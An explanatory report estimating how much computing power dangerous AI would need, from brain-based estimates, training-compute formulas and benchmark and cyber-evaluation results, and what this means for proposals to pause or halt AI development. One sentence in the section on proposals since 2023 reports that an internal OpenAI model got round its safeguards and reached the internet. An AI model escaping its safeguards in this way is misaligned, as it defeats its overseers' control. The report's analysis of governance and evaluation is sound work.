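# How much computing power dangerous AI would need, and what that means for a pause or halt

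## Compute, dangerous capability and the proposals to pause

Proposals to pause or halt AI development would stop the training of more capable AI systems, either until a set date or until some condition is met (a pause), or indefinitely (a halt). Most of the detailed proposals would do this by limiting compute, a term for both the computing work used to develop or run an AI system and the hardware that does it. Governments would find the specialised chips, move them into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and forbid training runs above a certain size.

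The proposals to pause depend on the assumption that building a dangerous system takes a great many chips, which nobody has established. If it takes tens of thousands, a halt could be enforced by monitoring large, conspicuous data centers, but if one gaming computer is enough, enforcement would mean monitoring almost everyone. Serious estimates range from a single gaming computer to clusters larger than any yet built.

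People who want the option of a halt know this. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring scheme, but they say this might not work if advanced models have already spread or if dangerous work has come to need very little compute. They list monitoring of consumer machines as a possible measure, but give it the lowest of their three readiness grades, which is for measures that don't yet have a working prototype.

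### FLOP, FLOP/s and chips

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People describe the size of a training run by its total FLOP, as in "a run of 10^24 FLOP". Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The total is sometimes written "FLOPs" and the speed "FLOPS", which differ only in the capital letter.

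President Biden's executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, set thresholds for both total operations and speed. Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Sastry and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A cluster running continuously at the speed threshold would reach the threshold for total operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

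Converting a FLOP figure into an amount of hardware requires a reference chip, usually Nvidia's H100. This data-centre chip performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at full use.

| Total work | On one H100 at full use | On 10,000 H100s at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 28 hours | 10 seconds |
| 10^22 FLOP | 116 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 years | 28 hours |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4) | 16,000 years | 1.6 years |

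Real runs take longer than this, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, identify the speed of a chip's memory and of the links between chips as bottlenecks. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s and got between 38 and 43 per cent of the chips' peak speed, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. At 40 per cent, every time in the table becomes two and a half times as long, and 10^24 FLOP takes about 79 H100-years instead of 32.

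### Training, inference and experiments

Training compute is the computing power a developer uses to produce a model. For a given method, it grows with the number of adjustable values in the model (its "weights") and the amount of data processed in training. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run the model afterwards, and it grows with the model's size and the number of copies running at once. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use for trial runs while looking for better methods. It matters to a halt because a limit on chips might also slow the search for methods that need fewer chips.

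Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (chips such as the H100) for training and then run on a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

How much compute a dangerous system needs depends on whether anybody has trained one yet. Before that happens, the authorities can look for big clusters, but afterwards they have to look for any machine that could store and run a copy of the model. Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring, so his plan focuses almost entirely on preventing the training.

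The "few GPUs" figure is only the least hardware that will run one copy of the model, and it's not obvious that one copy is enough for a catastrophe. A model that is only a nuisance on one server might be a serious danger as a hundred thousand copies running day and night, and those copies would need data centres. Inference in bulk takes a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues judge that most AI compute already goes to inference, and cite an Amazon estimate of 90 per cent for its own cloud. Some current models also do better when they run for longer on each problem. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of running time, its dangerous uses may be feasible only on the large clusters that inspectors would be watching anyway.

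### What counts as catastrophically dangerous

The compute requirement also depends on what the system must be able to do. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include any system that can directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop another system that can, or be modified to do either. The definition includes modification because a developer may release a model that looks harmless, which someone else then makes dangerous with a little more training.

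Barnett gives three reasons for counting systems that help with AI research, which makes the class much wider than a list of weapons would. First, a model that can automate AI research could rapidly improve AI methods just by running, without a large training run for inspectors to detect, and the improved methods could then produce a directly harmful successor. Second, such a model would undermine limits on research, which any halt lasting more than a few months probably needs in addition to limits on chips. Research limits are conceivable because the people able to push the frontier forward are few enough to track and interview, which would not be true of copied models. Third, an automated researcher is less obviously dangerous than a system that can, say, design a pathogen, so developers may feel freer to build one.

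The definition's weak point is the word "substantially". AI systems already do a good deal of the work at the companies that make them, so on a loose reading some might already qualify. Barnett treats existing systems as outside the class and would let people keep using them during a halt. The evidence on whether they belong outside it is mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed it in August 2026 and found good support for the claim that companies are automating more and more of their research, but only limited evidence that this is speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own benchmarking pointed to a faster trend after its Mythos models, while independent benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research institute, showed no recent speed-up. Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself.

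Wherever the line falls, the minimum compute for this broad class can't be higher than the minimum for a directly harmful system, because every directly harmful system belongs to the class. It may be much lower. An estimate of the compute needed to match or exceed a human mind could therefore be higher than the figure that matters for a halt.

### Why the proposals go through chips

A ban on dangerous capabilities, though more natural than limits on hardware, could take effect too late. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, or at best partway through, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests miss the failures nobody thought to test for. Once developers discover a dangerous capability, it may be too late to take the model back, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved checkpoints. Barnett describes verifiably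 deleting a model as an unsolved problem. A government could destroy every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to a rival.

By contrast, a developer has to plan how much compute a training run will use before it starts. A regulator can compare that plan with a limit and refuse the run before there is a model to delete.

Chips, unlike algorithms and data, are also physical objects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*, which summarises the work of Sastry and colleagues, calls them "detectable" and "excludable". Large clusters are hard to hide, and a government can keep someone from getting chips in a way that it can't with a published idea. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography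 machines that print the circuits. Measured by performance, most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large data centres. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips from the factory than to find chips already sold, and warns that chip numbers in smaller countries are growing quickly.

Compute is only a crude proxy for danger. Specialised systems can do impressive things with far less compute than general ones, which is presumably why the 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time, because methods improve and the same capability takes less compute each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour compute limits, accept that any fixed limit would soon be out of date and want expert panels to keep revising it. Revision works as long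 as the computing clusters needed to reach the new, lower limit can still be found.

### The proposals since 2023

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter, the best-known early proposal, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly agree. The letter hardly mentioned hardware. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others later called for a prohibition on superintelligence, with no fixed time limit, until there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both texts in support of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026 to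 stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, a word that IFP calls vague enough to cover many policies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slower progress in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* recounts. Sanders and Casar, also in September, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is operating, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

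The debate has intensified since October. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Eight days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legislation to slow it down. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants the government to be able to temporarily halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest model to train the next. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar responded that the country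 needs a ban (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

Several of these newer proposals don't count chips. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what a system can do, or what someone could easily modify it to do. Pachocki would base his limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity depends on how good the model is, not how much effort went into it, so a developer couldn't use better methods to get around the limit, as it can with a limit on FLOP. But the developer has to measure its own model. That may be enough for companies that have signed up to the limit, but it doesn't help an inspector find a group that hasn't. For that, the proposals still depend on chips, or on some much more intrusive way of watching people.

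That last prospect came up on a panel that Constantin (2026) covered on 21 November in *DealBook AGI panel*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His description is about right if a dangerous training run fits on a gaming card, but if the run needs 10,000 data-centre chips, the surveillance can fall mostly on chip factories and data centres.

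## Estimates from the human brain

Nobody has built a machine that can do everything a good scientist can, so nobody can measure how much compute it would take. The human brain offers indirect evidence. If a powerful enough computer could perform any mental task a brain can, then with the right program, matching a person would take no more computation than a brain does.

Dangerous AI could need a good deal less computing power than the human brain uses. The brain is made of cells that signal very slowly, and it evolved for survival, with almost no selection for skill at science or programming. A machine designed for those jobs might need less. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. He said that science surely makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that it isn't clear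 how much better.

The bound also doesn't show when, or whether, anyone will find the right program, because a working brain proves only that some method exists.

### Counting synapses

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the figure, for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. The method counts how many spikes pass through synapses each second, then multiplies by the FLOP a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one:

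(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. The last term accounts for a factor of 100, because neuroscientists disagree about how much of what happens at a synapse matters for thinking.

Carlsmith's other methods serve mainly as checks. The functional method takes the computing power artificial systems need to approximate the job of one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He takes the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low, although some models of neurons in the retina imply a higher figure. The limit method caps the computation the brain could be doing by combining its energy use with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The fourth method is based on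 how much information moves around the brain, and Carlsmith says he hasn't vetted its results.

Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of one H100, is more likely than not enough for the task. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s, the speed of a million H100s. He is a philosopher by training and warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumes a computer with enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy, so his estimates alone aren't enough to determine which real computers would be adequate.

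### One gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms as part of AI safety research, took that further step. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asks what it would take to run an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with a person's breadth of ability) that could invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes the method has been widely known for three years, which gives people time to make it efficient.

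Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers each number in it. He uses 10^14 synapses because he traces the higher count to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1, though he keeps both in his range. He uses 1 FLOP per spike, partly because one plausible model of how a neuron combines its inputs amounts to some AND and OR operations. The result is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

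Byrnes thinks even this is too high, because it is an estimate for simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Similarly, someone who understood the brain's learning method could program it directly on a chip. Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100, but says he offers no justification for the number.

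In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer who wanted a perfect software copy of it struggled to make one run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Copies good enough to play had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example shows how much more computing power an exact copy can need than a good-enough one. But the people who wrote the less exact copies knew what a Super Nintendo was doing, and nobody has that knowledge of the cortex.

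Byrnes doesn't reduce his estimate by the factor of 100, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative ceiling. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

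Ten years of better hardware and a fivefold cut in speed add only ten points to his estimate. This makes sense because his remaining doubts are mostly about ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, and a somewhat better gaming card wouldn't help much with those.

### Whether the memory would fit

A chip also has to store the system's information and retrieve it quickly. The 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) per second from its memory. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses. If each stored just one byte, the 4090 would take about 100 seconds to read all that data once, even if it fit in the card's memory.

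Byrnes's answer in 2023 was that the brain stores very little for its size, about 10 GB or less. He reasoned from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020:

- He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB, and that it knew about 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary, gossip and entomology as any person. A person's share of that kind of knowledge would then be about 1 GB.
- He guessed that this knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 GB for the whole.

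As a check, Byrnes calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which he thought was, if anything, too much. That is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. At 10 GB, the card could read all the system's stored knowledge 100 times a second.

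A reader then raised the case of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books, including telephone directories, nearly word for word. In June 2024 Byrnes called his 10 GB claim shaky and changed it to 100 GB or less. He also admitted that he had confused how much useful information a brain holds with how much it can hold. He now thinks a learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right.

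He kept his probabilities, saying that he had always allowed for error of this size. 

The 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for a 10 GB store of knowledge but not a 100 GB one. Byrnes partly addresses this limit by arguing that people seem to use only a small fraction of what they know at any moment. Someone may not connect a painting with a drawing they saw at school until a friend reminds them, which wouldn't happen if the brain searched all its knowledge for every thought. If the brain does work this way, a machine could keep most of its knowledge in slower storage, though whether that works depends on a design that nobody has.

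Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and AI hardware, read a draft and thought that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of the memory required, not the arithmetic. Byrnes reports two objections from Cannell. The first was that using a compressed memory takes more computation, so a brain compressed into 10 GB would need far more FLOP. The second was that GPT-3 can't know 100 times as much as a person, since people are more capable.

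Byrnes replied to the second argument that people are better at working out what they don't know, which he attributes to how they learn rather than to knowing more facts. He answered the first by comparing GPT-3 with the brain. One pass forward and back through GPT-3 takes about 3×10^11 FLOP. The language areas of the cortex, at a tenth of 10^14 FLOP/s, do about 3×10^12 FLOP in the third of a second that a thought might take. GPT-3, the more compact model, therefore uses a tenth as much computation per thought, whereas Cannell's argument implies that it should use more. A commenter who assumed a lower figure for the brain and a higher one for GPT-3 found the two roughly equal. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought. Byrnes did lower his probabilities a little after hearing from Cannell.

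### Why a brain might run badly on a GPU

Other readers accepted 10^14 operations a second for the brain but denied that a gaming card could perform them. GPUs reach their advertised speed on dense grids of numbers, where nearly every entry is nonzero. The brain is sparse, since most possible connections between neurons don't exist and most neurons aren't firing at any moment. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that a GPU would have to process 10^15 synapses, most of them zeros, 100 times a second. That would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

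The same commenter added that a GPU running a single brain would use each number only once after fetching it from memory. This takes about one byte of memory traffic per FLOP, or 10^14 bytes a second, which would require 100 RTX 4090s. A data centre running many copies of one model can use each fetched number for all of them, but a gaming PC running one copy can't.

An engineer who works on AI chips used a different method and reached a total close to Cannell's. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second to get 6.8×10^16 operations per second, which he thought 17 H100s could manage at their fastest setting. But at one byte per connection, the weights would fill 68 terabytes, and he estimated that holding them would take about 960 data-centre GPUs and perhaps $50 million. As in Cannell's estimate, the number of GPUs depends on memory rather than speed.

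Byrnes replies that nobody has to copy the brain neuron by neuron. The cortex contains small columns of about 100 neurons, and a programmer might replace each column with a single piece of code that does the same job. He also points out that existing models handle language, speech, images and motor control with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. The engineer conceded that 68 terabytes was probably more than necessary but still thought a 4090 was too small.

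Both sides have a point, because they are estimating different things. The critics estimate the computing power needed to copy the brain's wiring, while Byrnes estimates what a program would need to achieve the same results. His figure depends on someone understanding the brain well enough to write that program. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain run on little computation, make up for it by using more computing power, and still not have found the principle years later.

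### Higher guesses and lower ones

In early 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on Metaculus, a prediction website, was that an AGI built five years after the first one would need 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high. The only specific argument he found for such a large number in the discussion there came from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, who expected biology to have come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's energy limit. Byrnes replied that neurons spend much of their energy moving signals from place to place, not calculating. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the basic unit of thermal energy, and he didn't believe that each spike does millions of FLOP of useful work.

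The forecasters were also considering an easier test than matching von Neumann. Byrnes speculates that they imagined something like a much larger version of the language models of the time. In that case, 3×10^17 is a guess at how much computing power a crude method would need, and it could be right even if a better method would need far less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, gives much lower estimates. He has said that he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably fit it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. Yudkowsky also said he didn't know whether people would need a hundred years or a thousand to get close to the 1995 figure, so even if he is right, we can't conclude much from this about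 the next few decades.

A firm lower bound would be more useful to people planning a halt, but nobody seems to have one. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of compute is enough than to show that it is necessary. The 286 is slow enough to rule out with some confidence. Handling live video takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is more than the chip can do, and its 16 megabytes of memory seem too little to hold what a person knows.

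The 1995 computer is harder to dismiss. Another commenter observed that it could hold the genome of *Pelagibacter ubique*, a very simple bacterium with about 1.3 million letters of DNA, together with a rough model of the atoms in its largest protein. The commenter thought a program with that much space might be able to design better hardware for itself, and that it would be very hard to prove otherwise. This is far from evidence that such a program exists, but it does show that the known arguments don't establish a minimum speed anywhere near that of a modern gaming card.

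### From running to training

All these figures are for running a finished system. The brain also gives an estimate for training one, based on the computation it does as a person grows up. Twenty years is about 6.3×10^8 seconds, so a brain working at 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 6×10^22 FLOP by the age of twenty. Sixteen H100s would take 46 days to do that much at peak speed, or just under four months at the 40 per cent of peak that Meta achieved with Llama 3. The total falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, two thresholds that researchers have proposed for a halt.

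The answer changes in proportion to the speed one assumes for the brain:

| Estimate of the brain or AGI | Speed (FLOP/s) | H100s at full use | Twenty years at that speed (FLOP) | The same work on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's ceiling | 10^14 | 0.1 | 6×10^22 | under 2 hours |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1 | 6×10^23 | 18 hours |
| Sparse brain on dense hardware (commenter) | 10^17 | 100 | 6×10^25 | 73 days |
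| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3×10^17 | 300 | 2×10^26 | 7 months |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 1,000,000 | 6×10^29 | 2,000 years |

AI companies passed the training compute in the top row years ago. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP, or roughly five childhoods at Byrnes's figure, and Grok 4 took about 8,000. If Byrnes is right about the brain, current methods are far less efficient than it is, and the compute requirement could fall a very long way. If 10^17 is closer to the truth, Grok 4 used only about eight childhoods' worth, and the requirement has much less room to fall. The comparison is loose, since language models contain far more knowledge than any twenty-year-old but are worse at other things.

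It also isn't obvious that an AI could learn as quickly as a child. Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to the age of twenty takes about 20 times the compute of employing that engineer for one year. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks the ratio of training compute to a year's running compute might be several hundred million for AI. A year at 10^14 FLOP/s is about 3×10^21 FLOP. Twenty times that is the childhood figure again, but 300 million times that is about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

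Byrnes doesn't have a good explanation for the gap. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with one possible explanation, which applies the rules relating a language model's size to the amount of data it should train on. By those rules, a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died long before that, so our brains evolved to learn for much less time. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that rules fitted to language models apply to the cortex. He also thinks the ratio matters less than it seems, because he expects the trained model's weights to leak eventually, and adapting a leaked model takes far less compute than training a new one.

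### Cotra's anchors

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. To answer, she had to estimate how much computation training it would take. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she made several guesses based on biology and took a weighted average. The largest was the computation done by every animal brain in the history of evolution, which Alexander puts at 10^45 FLOP, an amount best regarded as out of reach.

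The more sober guesses started with a system about as large as the brain and depended on how far ahead it would have to plan. A system that learns from the results of its plans has to wait for those results. If each lesson takes a week of the system's time instead of a second, learning takes about 600,000 times as much computing. If each lesson takes a year, it takes about 30 million times as much. An estimate can therefore start from the same brain as Byrnes's and be millions of times higher.

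Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about twenty years too late. He blames her estimate of how quickly methods improve and thinks the anchors held up well. He says her forecast would barely change if she dropped every anchor except the one for a brain-sized system that plans hours or days ahead. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes his defence of the anchors, arguing that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A forecast that is too late can't settle this disagreement, because overestimating the compute needed and underestimating the rate of progress both push the date later.

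### Would a cheap method come first?

Byrnes expects future AI to need as little compute as the low estimates. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) he predicts that language models will never become AGI, and that researchers will eventually find a different kind of AI that works more like the brain. Training it from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute that companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP, so this means about 2×10^22 FLOP, or three weeks on ten H100s at full use. Byrnes sometimes speaks of training on a single gaming card, which is harder to reconcile with that number because an RTX 4090 would need more than seven years.

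His main evidence is again the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks run one general learning method. The brain's design has to fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body, and that design changed little between chimpanzees and people. So he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He expects the discovery of this core to be "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but admits that nobody knows.

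So far the evidence favours the existing approach. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that no new paradigm had appeared and that language models had mostly kept improving as predicted. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that even if language models stall, there's little reason to expect a replacement soon, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's method. Another thought cheaper compute had improved the odds of finding a replacement. This commenter put a human lifetime's worth of compute at about 3×10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030, so many more people could afford to experiment at that scale.

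The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who accepts that a new paradigm is possible but doubts that it would need little compute at first. He argues that researchers would first have a poor version, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. They would run it on the enormous clusters already built for language models, and probably combine it with those models. He expects that making the method as efficient as the brain would take a while. His example is the game of Go, where programs took many years to go from competent to superhuman. He estimates that even with the later AlphaGo methods, going from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human took roughly 30 to 300 times more compute.

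Byrnes answers that a half-finished version wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would still be better at everything. By the time the new method could do something they can't, it would be almost complete, and he estimates that at most 30 person-years of work would remain. Another commenter replied that evolution found the brain's method in small steps, each of which must have been useful on its own, so partial versions ought to be useful too. Someone else countered that a person copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in.

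They also disagree about where the discovery would happen. Byrnes thinks a start-up or a university group could well make it, since people do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. Greenblatt expects that someone will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Such a system would meet Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous AI, and if Greenblatt is right, it would first appear on hardware that inspectors could find.

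## What dangerous capabilities have required so far

Existing AI models give more direct evidence than the brain does. If a model can do something dangerous, the compute used to train it was enough, at least with its developer's methods. So it should be possible to estimate the compute required by listing each model's capabilities alongside its training compute.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the most capable models, but they haven't published the training compute of their closed 2026 models, which customers can use only through the companies' servers. Most of what outsiders can work out about training compute comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

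### Six times parameters times tokens

Language models process text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. For a model with N weights (or parameters), trained on D tokens, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. During training, the computer must also work out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter.

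Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these, N counts only the active parameters, the ones that a given token uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives both numbers for its largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens:

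6 × (4.9×10^10) × (3.3×10^13) ≈ 9.7×10^24 FLOP

10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take 28 days to do that much computation. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give an answer 33 times too high. Epoch AI also multiplies by 6 in its notes on an earlier DeepSeek model.

The formula leaves out the extra arithmetic needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. The figure also covers only the 33 trillion tokens of the main run. It excludes failed runs, experiments and the later training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding and then taught a single model to imitate them. The whole project therefore took more than 10^25 FLOP.

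When a developer publishes its hardware instead, one can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, whose developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so at 40 per cent of peak speed the run would take about 3×10^24 FLOP. That cluster is much smaller than people usually have in mind when they talk about large models.

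Often only one of the two numbers, active parameters or training tokens, is available. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model when its weights came out in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used, the training took about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4.

### Compute and general ability

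Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates training compute where it can:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3×10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
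| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | closed | no estimate | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | closed | no estimate | 158 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the compute, if both estimates are right. The Grok 4 estimate could be far off. The estimate for GPT-4 is firmer, and Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. Some of the saving may come from training on the output of larger models, in which case the smaller run partly depends on someone having already done a larger one.

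In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models can therefore serve as a rough substitute for missing compute figures. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute it took to train Claude Opus 4.6, but if an open model with a known training run matches it a few months later, the compute used for the open model is enough for that level of ability.

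### Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a long attack without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes its main test, a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The network has no defenders, so a good result doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

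In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. These are the most worrying results on record, but neither company has published how much compute it used to train these models.

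AISI tested open-weight models on the network test and on 70 shorter tasks, which ranged from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for people with ten years' experience. On the shorter tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that came out five months earlier. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. The open models compared less well with closed ones on the network test. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for eleven steps but then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones overall, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

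DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most useful of these cases because its training compute is known. Its main run used about 10^25 FLOP, which was enough to match Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks but, with DeepSeek's methods, not on a long attack.

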